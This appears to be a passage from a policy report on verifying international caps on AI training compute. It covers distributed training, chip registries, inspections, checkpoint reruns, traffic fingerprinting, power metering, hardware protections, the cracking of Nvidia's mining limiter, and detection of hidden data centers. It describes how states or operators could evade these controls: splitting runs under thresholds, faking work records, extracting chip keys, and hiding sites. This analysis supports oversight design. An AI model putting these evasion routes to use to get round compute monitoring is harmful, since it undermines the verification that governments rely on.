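Covenant-72B was a good model by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent against Llama's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues note that the two models differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of spreading out the work. Psyche Consilience, an earlier model trained over the internet, had 40 billion parameters but scored only 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing among the four possible answers to each question would give 25 percent.

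Training across many sites not only spends time on communication but also achieves less with each operation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates this second loss from earlier experiments. Going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the computation. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data center for the same result. The same extrapolation raises the 20 sites above to about 40 and the 200 to about 700. These figures are rough, and the Google results suggest that newer methods lose less, at least with eight groups and fairly small models.

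Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier models. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI still doubts that internet runs will catch up this decade, because it expects small companies to struggle to assemble enough chips.

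For a treaty, how close such training runs are to the cap matters more than how close they are to the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of MIRI's proposed cap. If their compute grew 20-fold a year, such runs would pass the cap about three months after Covenant-72B and reach 10²⁷ FLOP after two and a half years.

But these developers had no reason to hide. They recruited participants openly and published their results. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so every site in the Covenant-72B run would have been just above MIRI's threshold and subject to inspection, while the sites in INTELLECT-1 would have been below it. A secret project would have to acquire chips and staff for dozens of sites without anyone revealing it, and the experiments do not test whether that is possible.

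*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more sweeping argument by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computers. This objection would be strong if any computer would do, but the two internet runs in the table used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of specialized chips at every site, and few factories can make such chips. The objection will become stronger if ordinary computers can do more of the work. Epoch AI points out that the volunteers of Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, once supplied enough computing power to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. However, they did so publicly, and AI training is harder to divide among home computers than protein simulations are.

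### Whether link limits or a registry closes the gap

The proposed limits on connections between clusters are too loose to stop training runs spread across them. The American proposal of 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second would allow 16 times the download speed in the Covenant-72B run, and more than Google used between its four regions. A limit low enough to stop such runs would have to be below the speed of many household connections.

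Inside an inspected site, a verifier could impose such a limit on chips that only exchange text with users. But small owners need their connections for other things, and no inspector would be there to check whether they had added another cable. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but he expects that capable opponents might get around this.

Rahman finds that MIRI's 16-chip line does not by itself stop distributed training. He favors a registry of chips and a cap on each small site's memory over limits on connection speed. A memory cap works because a site has to hold the model it trains. With less memory, it must either train a smaller model or split the model with other sites, which requires much more communication. Barnett thinks such a cap might be sufficient. If it were not, he would lower the 16-chip line or give the task to intelligence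 agencies.

A registry counts chips wherever they are, so an owner gains nothing by dividing them among several buildings. The less efficient distributed training is, the more chips the owner must acquire, which makes the registry more useful. But a registered chip can join a forbidden training run without moving. MIRI's draft covers linked chips as well as chips in one place. Under it, 20 sites training one model would legally count as a single cluster of 320 chips, though it would be difficult to prove that they are linked.

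Random visits would help more than one might expect. Suppose that inspectors visit 1 percent of registered small sites each month, and that a visit always reveals whether a site has joined a larger run. The chance that they visit at least one of 20 participating sites during a year is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91 percent,

because 20 sites over 12 months give them 240 chances. With 40 sites the figure is over 99 percent. A run at two sites, enough to reach MIRI's cap in a year, would have only a 21 percent chance of a visit. Registration and random visits could therefore work well for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP or higher, and poorly for the cap that MIRI wants. In reality a visit would sometimes miss the evidence, and inspectors could visit only the sites they knew about.

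Metering or operating licenses could cover some of the remaining gap. If small owners received licenses for only a tenth of their chips' capacity unless they explained why they needed more, a secret run would take ten times as many sites. The chips would have to enforce the license against their own owners, so the protection would be weakest against owners with help from a government laboratory.

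### Where the combination is weak

A two-tier system needs both methods to work. States must admit foreign inspectors to the large sites, and the chips in the small ones must be able to keep a key secret. A state that wants to cheat can choose whichever tier is easier to evade. If armies keep their chips in sites with reduced access, as MIRI's draft allows, and smaller owners rely on firmware that an expert could alter, the state could try to cheat in either tier.

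Older chips are a particular concern because they can be harder to verify. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for instance, cannot attest the H100. If such chips stay with small owners, they will also get the least supervision. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of Google's chips at once with little loss of quality, despite the difference in speed. An agreement that tracked new chips carefully but ignored old ones would therefore miss hardware that is useful for the same training run.

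The boundary also affects what owners do. Someone who wants 24 chips has a reason to buy 16 and let a partner buy the other 8. Most people who did this would only want to avoid inspections, but they would fill the registry with clusters just below the line, making a real violator harder to notice.

A developer can also split work among sites that are all under inspection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a customer who divides a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The companies would have trouble detecting this unless they shared information about their customers' traffic. In a combined system, an inspector at one data center might see only a small permitted job, and the registry might show no violation at a dozen laboratories, even though all of these sites were working on the same model. The verifier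 would need one set of records for both tiers, organized by who controls the work as well as by where the chips are.

### Moving chips between tiers

Chips will move between tiers as data centers replace old equipment, laboratories close, and companies buy one another. In the system Barnett describes, new chips go only to monitored data centers, so the number in small holdings can grow only if the verifier lets some chips leave those data centers. The verifier could lose track of chips each time it releases them.

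Suppose a data center wants to sell 16 old H100s to a university that has none. The transfer rules in MIRI's draft, combined with a registry and location checks, suggest a procedure like this:

1. The data center gives 14 days' notice. The verifier confirms that the university, and anyone who works with it, will stay within the limit.
2. Inspectors match the serial number of each chip with its signed identity, and test any on-chip controls before the chips leave.
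3. They seal the crate, and everyone who handles it signs a custody record.
4. The university connects the chips by an agreed date. Servers nearby time their replies, and the verifier records the results for comparison with later checks.
5. The verifier moves the chips to the registry of small holdings. Until then, they remain on the data center's account, so the seller has to explain any that disappear.

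Moving chips into an inspected site is simpler, but inspectors should not assume that an arriving chip is sound. Its previous owner may have altered the firmware or kept a copy of the private key, so the verifier would have to stop accepting replies from the old address.

The rules also need to limit how many chips leave in total. If the same data center sold 1,600 H100s in lots of 16, each of the hundred buyers would be within the limit. Together the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, before losses, which is 50 times MIRI's cap. The verifier could require buyers to be unrelated, accept only chips with working licenses, or release only as many chips as its inspectors could visit often enough.

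A general release of gathered chips would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. If the new controls proved flawed, the verifier would have to bring the chips back, and MIRI's draft allows 120 days for the original consolidation. In that time, 96 H100s could reach the draft's cap, while reaching a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 96,000. A state that wanted the lower cap could therefore release only very small clusters until it was almost certain that the controls worked. The higher cap would leave time to correct a mistake.

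## Cheating with chips the inspectors already know about

A state that has declared its chips can still misuse them. The operator of an inspected site could lie about what the chips are doing or secretly remove some. An owner who keeps chips on private premises could do the same, and could also spend months alone with the hardware, trying to make it send false reports.

Inspectors at a site can repeat some of the declared work, record the data that enter and leave, and measure electricity use, so they do not have to rely on what the chips report.

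### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier could use them to check an operator's records. The operator records the code, data and checkpoints for each job. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training that should lead from the first to the second, and compares the results. For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of users' requests.

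A fairly small sample goes a long way. If 1 percent of the work segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how much work the site does. Ten thousand H100s running for thirty days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, or 72,000 segments of 100 chip-hours each. Rerunning 300 of these would take 42 H100s about a month.

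At that site, 1 percent of a month's capacity is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the cap in MIRI's draft agreement. At that rate, the operator would have to cheat for four months to reach the cap, and would have less than one chance in 100,000 of passing 300 checks in each of those months. A cheating operator has better odds at a larger site. With 100,000 H100s, the operator could reach the cap in one month by falsifying only 0.39 percent of the work. Three hundred checks would then have a 69 percent chance of finding a false segment, and the verifier would need about 775 checks to bring that chance back to 95 percent.

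These figures hold only if the verifier recognizes every false segment it reruns. If it recognized only half of them, the 95 percent figure would fall to 78 percent. AI chips do not always produce identical results, so a rerun can differ slightly from the original even when no one has cheated. In some training experiments, this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

A dishonest operator might also invent a training history that a rerun would not expose. The verifier can make this harder by requiring that training start from random numbers and use the data in a random order that the operator did not choose. Researchers have run only limited tests of these defenses. A random order is impossible in some kinds of reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it learns.

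Random checks are poor at finding rare faults. If an operator joined pieces of two different runs and presented them as one, perhaps only the segment at the join would be false. The 300 checks would have a 0.4 percent chance of finding one false segment among 72,000. Baker and colleagues would therefore also test every segment in ways that take little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

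The reruns need a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply, guard and run the chips so that the operator cannot tamper with them. The operator would control everything that left the building so that the verifier could not steal the code.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A secret training run is much less useful if the finished model can never leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The check would work as follows:

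1. The verifier receives the hashes and records when each one arrived. It does not see the data.
2. The operator stores the data for as long as the agreement requires.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them. If the operator substitutes something else, the hashes will not match.
4. The data go to a secure facility, where computers check whether the declared work would have produced them.

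An operator could still try to hide information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their address labels. To prevent this, the device would even out the timing and overwrite the unused parts with random numbers that both sides helped generate. Splitters on the optical cables would let the operator see everything the verifier received, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. They intend the design for sites with 100,000 chips or more.

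The device would block the export of a secret run's results, but not the run itself. A single 100-gigabit link, a typical size at the edge of a data center, could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 seconds at full speed. Recording must therefore be continuous, and guards have to make sure nobody adds another cable or walks out with a storage drive. Even then, staff could use a forbidden model inside the building and leave with what they had learned from it.

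Recording the traffic inside a cluster would reveal more about the work itself, but a recorder could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues calculate that one recorder could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Recorders are easier to add between servers than between individual chips, because the fastest chip-to-chip links use proprietary technology. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

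### Measuring power

Inspectors can tell from a site's power use whether its chips are busy, but they can't easily tell how much computation the chips have done. A chip may do useful work at from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the software.

One method that Baker and colleagues describe is to count the hours for which the chips were active and subtract the hours that the declared work should have taken:

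chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed efficiency).

An H100 with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Suppose the site with 10,000 H100s declares 10²⁵ FLOP of permitted inference in a month. If the verifier assumes 40 percent efficiency, that work would account for 6.9 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours. But if the operator has secretly reached 50 percent, the work took only 5.6 million. In the remaining 1.6 million chip-hours, the chips could perform 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same efficiency, three times the cap in MIRI's draft. The verifier could assume 50 percent instead, but it would then suspect every honest operator who managed only 40 percent.

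Power readings could narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector with temporary access to the code watch the chips do approved work and record the pattern of their power use. Later readings should stay close to that pattern. They think that without such a baseline, a state could easily disguise a training run as inference.

Some variation is unavoidable, however. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of a month's capacity is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice MIRI's cap but only a quarter of a percent of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, so power meters alone are too imprecise to verify MIRI's cap at large sites.

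The methods support one another. An operator who records fake work to account for the hours of a secret run risks being caught if inspectors rerun that work, and one who leaves the run out of the records has to explain the electricity it used.

### Missing chips and the people who would know

Inspectors can check for missing chips by counting all of them instead of taking a sample. A hundred stolen H100s would need almost four months to reach MIRI's cap, so a full count every 90 days would expose the theft in time. A thousand would need only twelve days, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras and exit searches. A thief might leave a dead chip in the rack to keep the count unchanged, so inspectors should also have each chip sign a new message or run a short test.

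Any of these frauds would need help from staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors hold regular private meetings with employees, so that a government could not easily keep a potential whistleblower away from the inspectors. This protection may weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would know what a cluster was doing.

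### Protecting a chip in its owner's hands

The verifier cannot permanently keep its own instruments beside dispersed chips, so it depends on each chip and its casing. CNAS proposes building a hardened security module into every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the firmware was genuine and up to date, and would block the chip from working otherwise. Owners would therefore have to install fixes for any firmware flaws discovered later to keep using their chips.

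A tamper-evident enclosure shows lasting marks if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop such enclosures in one to five years, but note that they detect tampering without preventing it. A tamper-proof device should also stop the attack. For example, the sealed case designed by Petrie and colleagues would wipe the key that signs the chip's reports. During a spot inspection, the verifier could examine the enclosure, test the chip, and compare the chip's manufacturing imperfections with an earlier record to check that nobody had replaced it.

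If these protections work, they have an advantage over instruments at a site. Baker and colleagues note that a secure chip can report directly on its code and data, while a power meter allows only an estimate. On-chip controls could therefore eventually leave the smallest margin of error, which would matter most under a low cap.

Researchers with physical access have defeated protections on commercial secure processors. Baker and colleagues call the industry's record mixed at best, citing several cases in which individuals on small budgets got past leading companies' security features. A government would have more money and more chips to practice on. It would also have no reason to publish its success, so a verifier should not assume a chip is secure just because nobody has announced a way to break it. O'Gara and colleagues accept that the protections may have to withstand attacks by states.

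Chip makers have had limited reason to prepare for this. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. Experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Companies that reward outsiders for finding hardware flaws seldom offer more than $100,000, roughly the price of three H100s. A state that could secretly free 10,000 of its chips from a treaty's limits would gain the use of hardware worth about $300 million.

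Protection may still be useful despite the history of broken processors. In the early to mid-2010s people often removed the restrictions on iPhones, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. Defeating one chip in a laboratory is also different from secretly defeating thousands. Still, because protected processors have been broken before, a treaty should not depend on a protected chip until independent teams with the resources of a government have tried to break it.

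### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold a product with a usage limit that many owners wanted to remove. In early 2021, graphics cards were hard to buy because of demand from people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, which would leave more cards for gamers. It also introduced a separate line of processors for miners, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to keep the two groups of customers apart.

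According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would keep users from removing the card's limit on Ethereum mining. A driver is the software through which a computer controls the card. The card went on sale on February 25. By March 16, Nvidia had accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit in some setups (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The cards accepted it because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which had no expiry date.

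A later driver restored the limit on the RTX 3060, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May 2021 Nvidia introduced more cards with a limiter. Programmers then found ways to mine on them at 70 percent of full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that a full year passed before software from NiceHash, a mining company, removed the limit completely. The software raised the mining speed of an RTX 3080 Ti from at most 88 million attempts a second to 117 million. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* adds that the newest version of the limiter, used on two card models, still worked at that point.

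In October 2022, a user found that Nvidia's latest driver no longer applied the mining limit. According to Shilov's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, Nvidia probably dropped it because Ethereum had by then stopped rewarding miners. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) suggests instead that the company wanted to clear unsold stock. Neither article cites an explanation from Nvidia.

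The limiter worked for less than three weeks on the first card and partly worked for about a year on many later ones. It is an imperfect precedent for a treaty because Nvidia designed it to discourage miners, and a license that counts clock cycles should be simpler than the limiter. A control built into hardware and tested by outside experts could last much longer.

But the attackers were also much weaker than a government. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day, which was enough to motivate them. They advertised their success to attract users, so Nvidia soon knew that the limiter had failed, whereas a state breaking a treaty would keep its method secret. Nvidia's own release process caused the first large failure, so better protection against owners would not have prevented it. An expiring license might have limited the damage, because Nvidia could have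 refused to renew it for cards that still used the faulty driver.

### How far one failure spreads

Anyone with an RTX 3060 card could download the faulty driver, though it lifted the limit only in some setups. A flaw in the design of an AI chip could free every chip of that type from its limits, wherever it was, while a corrupt operator at an inspected site could free only the chips in that building. The table shows how long the freed chips would need to reach the lowest and highest proposed caps, assuming each is as powerful as an H100 and they work together without losses.

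| Failure | Chips freed | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted site | 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| One corrupted large site | 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| A flaw in a chip type of which one country has 2 million | 2,000,000 | 8 minutes | 6 days |

Under the low cap, confining a failure to one site helps little, because one corrupted site is enough for a violation. Under the high cap, confinement helps a great deal, because a forbidden run at one site would take long enough to give other states months to notice. A flaw in a common chip might let a government finish the run within weeks by using many sites, even though chips work together less efficiently when they are spread out.

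How quickly an attacker can exploit a flaw across many chips depends on the work each chip requires. A software method can reach thousands of chips in a day. If every chip has its own key and extracting it takes ten hours of laboratory work, fifty technicians could free 1,000 chips in five weeks of ordinary working time. They would need more than three years to free the 32,000 chips that could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Separate keys are therefore a much better defense under a high cap, though they would not help against a thief who stole the control key.

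Inspections can also fail at many sites at once. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, jointly checked designs for recorders and sensors, but a government that learned to deceive one sensor could then deceive those at every site. It might also order all the operators on its territory to cheat. Using two kinds of sensor would reduce the first risk, and using inspectors who answer to other states would reduce the second.

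The larger difference is that flaws in a chip's built-in protections are harder to repair than faults in instruments outside the chip. Inspectors can replace a faulty power meter without moving the AI chips, and can insist on a shutdown until then. Engineers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually cannot fix a flaw in the chip's circuits after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. For chips that a rival government owns, the difficulty of repair is a strong argument for relying on outside instruments until the built-in protections have survived serious attacks.

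### How far inspection visits restore confidence

Occasional visits make it less of an advantage that the owner has time alone with the chips. The visits work best if tampering leaves permanent marks, which an inspector can still find months later. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could be secure enough wherever such visits are possible.

The number of visits this takes depends on the cap. If a country spreads a million H100s evenly across 1,000 sites, one site could reach MIRI's cap in twelve days. To have a 95 percent chance of visiting that site within those twelve days, inspectors would have to go to 950 sites, or about 79 a day. Inspectors could guard the same chips more easily in ten buildings of 100,000 each.

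A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 32 of the sites for a year. If their owners opened the enclosures at the start, inspectors who visited 90 randomly chosen sites during the year would have a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 32. Visits could therefore make up for much of the weakness of dispersed chips when the cap is high.

Both calculations assume that an inspector can recognize tampering. But an attack through software might leave the enclosure untouched, and an altered chip might behave correctly while the inspector was watching. Inspectors could dismantle some chips in a laboratory. Dismantling 300 would cost about $9 million in chips. If the laboratory recognized every alteration, this would have a 95 percent chance of exposing an owner who had altered 1 percent of the stock. In a stock of a million chips, that 1 percent would be 10,000, enough to reach MIRI's cap in 28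 hours.

Owners could also claim that the altered chips had gone missing, so the verifier would have to limit how many unexplained losses it accepted.

Inspectors may not find a broken enclosure until after the forbidden training run has ended. Other states can then respond to the violation, but the model will already exist. If inspectors find an altered chip in an undamaged enclosure, they can no longer trust the enclosures on other chips of the same type. Those chips would have to be switched off or moved to guarded sites until engineers found the flaw, so even an agreement that leaves most chips with their owners would need some guarded sites in reserve.

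## Finding chips that nobody declared

Cameras and reruns apply only to chips in declared sites, and location checks work only on registered chips. If an owner never reported a chip, no inspector has counted it and no server is set up to check for its replies, so neither system would show anything wrong. On-chip controls do have one advantage here, because a chip built to need an operating license would stop when the license ran out, even if the verifier didn't know where it was. The chips in use today have no such requirement, and an owner who meant to hide them would not add one.

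To find such chips, the verifier can compare records to work out how many are missing, or search for the buildings that house them.

### What the public count covers

Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

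These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents and not physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures capacity in that unit, and the parts add up if one reads them this way. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, which would be 14.3 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates gives Elon Musk's xAI about 0.55 million H100-equivalents and the cloud company CoreWeave 0.85 million:

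14.3 + 0.55 + 0.85 = 15.7 million.

The number of physical chips is lower, because one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. CoreWeave's 520,000 GPUs had the capacity of 852,000 H100s. If the same ratio held everywhere, the 20.2 million H100 equivalents would be about 12 million chips. This conversion is rough, but the physical count matters for any job that has to be done chip by chip, such as retrofitting or matching serial numbers.

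A verifier may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips in mapped data centers at 15 percent. That seems to be an early figure from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, when the map covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the map had grown to cover 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

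### Adding up what the factories made

Production reconciliation starts at the factories and subtracts every chip that the verifier can account for:

missing = produced − declared − exported − retired − destroyed.

In the notes to the treaty text for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, inspectors would start their count with high-bandwidth memory and processors, then follow the chips through packaging (which joins the two in one unit), testing and server assembly. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The same plants make phone processors, but inspectors can recognize an AI chip by its large memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices.

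Suppose a country's chip maker reports 1,000,000 finished chips of one type. Inspectors find 900,000 in declared sites and the registry. Another 60,000 went to a second member state, whose inspectors now count them. Sealed storage holds 15,000 retired chips, and the verifier watched the destruction of 20,000. That leaves 5,000 missing.

The chip maker's own total may also be wrong, so inspectors compare it with the supply of parts. If each chip needs six stacks of memory, a million chips need 6,000,000. The memory suppliers recorded deliveries of 6,240,000, enough for another 40,000 chips. The packaging plant can show inspectors 30,000 failed units, each containing six stacks. The remaining 60,000 stacks are unexplained and could have gone into 10,000 unreported chips. This raises the possible gap to 15,000 chips. If each matched an H100, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft,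 in 19 hours. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed cap, would take a little over two years.

An obvious way for a plant to cheat would be to label good chips as defective and sell them. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the scrap and watch the plant destroy it.

Epoch AI already does something similar with public data. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes estimating how much memory, packaging and silicon wafer its chip sales estimates would require, then comparing those amounts with industry estimates of supply. An inspectorate with access to factory records should get much better numbers, but the public count shows what can go wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a correction in April 2026 removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5 percent of the total, because Oracle's chips had also been counted under "Other".

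Timing causes errors too. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. After chips leave that inventory, they spend weeks or months with server makers and in unfinished data centers. If a country received a million chips a year and each took six weeks to reach a declared rack, about 115,000 would be on the way at any time. The verifier would need custody records for each of them, by serial number, or a thief could pass off stolen chips as late deliveries.

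Even a small error in the records leaves a great deal of computing power unaccounted for. One percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents could perform about 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than six times the highest proposed cap and 6,400 times MIRI's. Clerical mistakes would probably explain most of the missing chips, and a cheat would have to collect the rest and link them. But to rule out a violation within a year from the records alone, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.16 percent of the stock under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and all but 32 H100-equivalents worldwide under MIRI's cap.

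If the verifier could not monitor production well enough, states could ban the making of new AI chips, a fallback the treaty notes mention. Inspectors would still have to visit chip plants to check that none were making AI chips, and the world would lose whatever useful work the new chips could have done.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The IAEA compares the nuclear material that enters a plant with what leaves and what remains inside, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on seals, cameras and visits.

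Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object with a serial number. Plutonium in a processing plant is partly liquid and powder, and some of it sticks to the pipes. An honest chip maker could in principle get its count exactly right. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink much. A chip in a box also gives off no radiation for a detector to pick up.

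### Chips that stop checking in

Reconciliation produces a total but does not identify the missing chips. Check-ins identify missing chips that are already in the registry. Each chip responds to a signed message at regular intervals, and the verifier follows up when one stops responding.

Many chips would fail to report for innocent reasons. If 2 percent of 12 million registered chips were broken, in storage or disconnected on a given day, the verifier would have 240,000 alarms. A thief who took 1,000 chips would add less than half a percent to that number. Even if inspectors treated each server of eight chips as a single case, they would have 30,000 cases.

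The verifier could look for owners with too many alarms instead of investigating each one. An owner with 10,000 chips would normally have about 200 offline. If chips failed independently, that number would rarely exceed 228 by chance. An owner who stayed under this limit could hide at most about 28 chips, which would need more than a year to reach MIRI's cap. But an owner with a million chips could hide about 280, which would need only six weeks. Real failures also come in groups, as when a whole rack loses power, so the verifier would have to set a looser limit.

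A large owner could hide many more chips by exaggerating its failure rate. If it had a million chips and reported that 2 percent were offline when only 1 percent were, it could remove 10,000 of them without setting off an unusual number of alarms.

The verifier can catch this by asking to see a random sample of the silent chips. If half of them are missing, checking five gives a 97 percent chance of picking at least one that the owner cannot produce. If only 280 of 20,280 are missing, a 95 percent chance requires about 220 checks. That many checks is manageable for a big owner with a permanent inspection team, but not for thousands of small owners. An owner could also present a dead chip with a false serial number, so inspectors should compare each chip with the manufacturer's records.

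Check-ins therefore help against theft of registered chips, but they do not help with chips that their owners bought before the agreement and kept out of the registry.

### How small a data center inspectors can find

The verifier has to find those chips by looking for the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well satellites, aircraft and electricity records can detect a site as it gets smaller. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach the highest proposed cap.

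| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Chance of finding it | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Good, but uncertain if a state hides it | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers on a small building | Mostly good, much worse if hidden | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor | 32 years |
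| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; it fits in a 12-meter container | Negligible | 320 years |

Whether an undeclared site can be spotted depends mostly on its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but it produces so much heat that it usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to notice. Cooling towers become uneconomical somewhere below 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use the same kind of cooling equipment as supermarkets and offices.

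The direct evidence for the 10 MW line is very thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show where detection begins to fail, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with better images and more effort.

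A search also depends on how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data center. If it made that mistake with 1 percent of ordinary buildings, scanning a million of them would give inspectors 10,000 false leads.

The notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rank the sizes similarly. They describe sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find and sites with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, but express uncertainty about sites with 1,000. The notes cite no measurements, so this ranking is mostly opinion.

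Some large sites may also escape notice. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. It also warns that its map may miss many data centers below 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable at a tenth of that size, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites. Epoch AI also usually learns of a site from news reports, building permits or the owner's announcements before it buys a satellite image, and a government with a secret data center would supply none of these.

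Newer chips make the 10 MW line less useful. By Epoch AI's figures, 10,000 H100s need almost 15 MW with their servers and other computing equipment, while 4,000 Blackwell B200s, with about the same total computing capacity, need only 8.3 MW.

Electricity records can narrow the search because data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, but aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The United States has 137 cryptocurrency mines large enough for its energy statistics agency to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out some company-owned and Chinese ones. There could be up to 30,000 above 1 MW, and inspectors would also have to distinguish these from hospitals and cold-storage warehouses with similar loads.

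A state can weaken each method by generating its own electricity off the grid, refusing to let surveillance aircraft fly over, or putting the chips underground. Training traffic stays on cables inside the building, where outside eavesdroppers would not see it. Seismic sensors might pick up vibration from underground cooling equipment, but they must be nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

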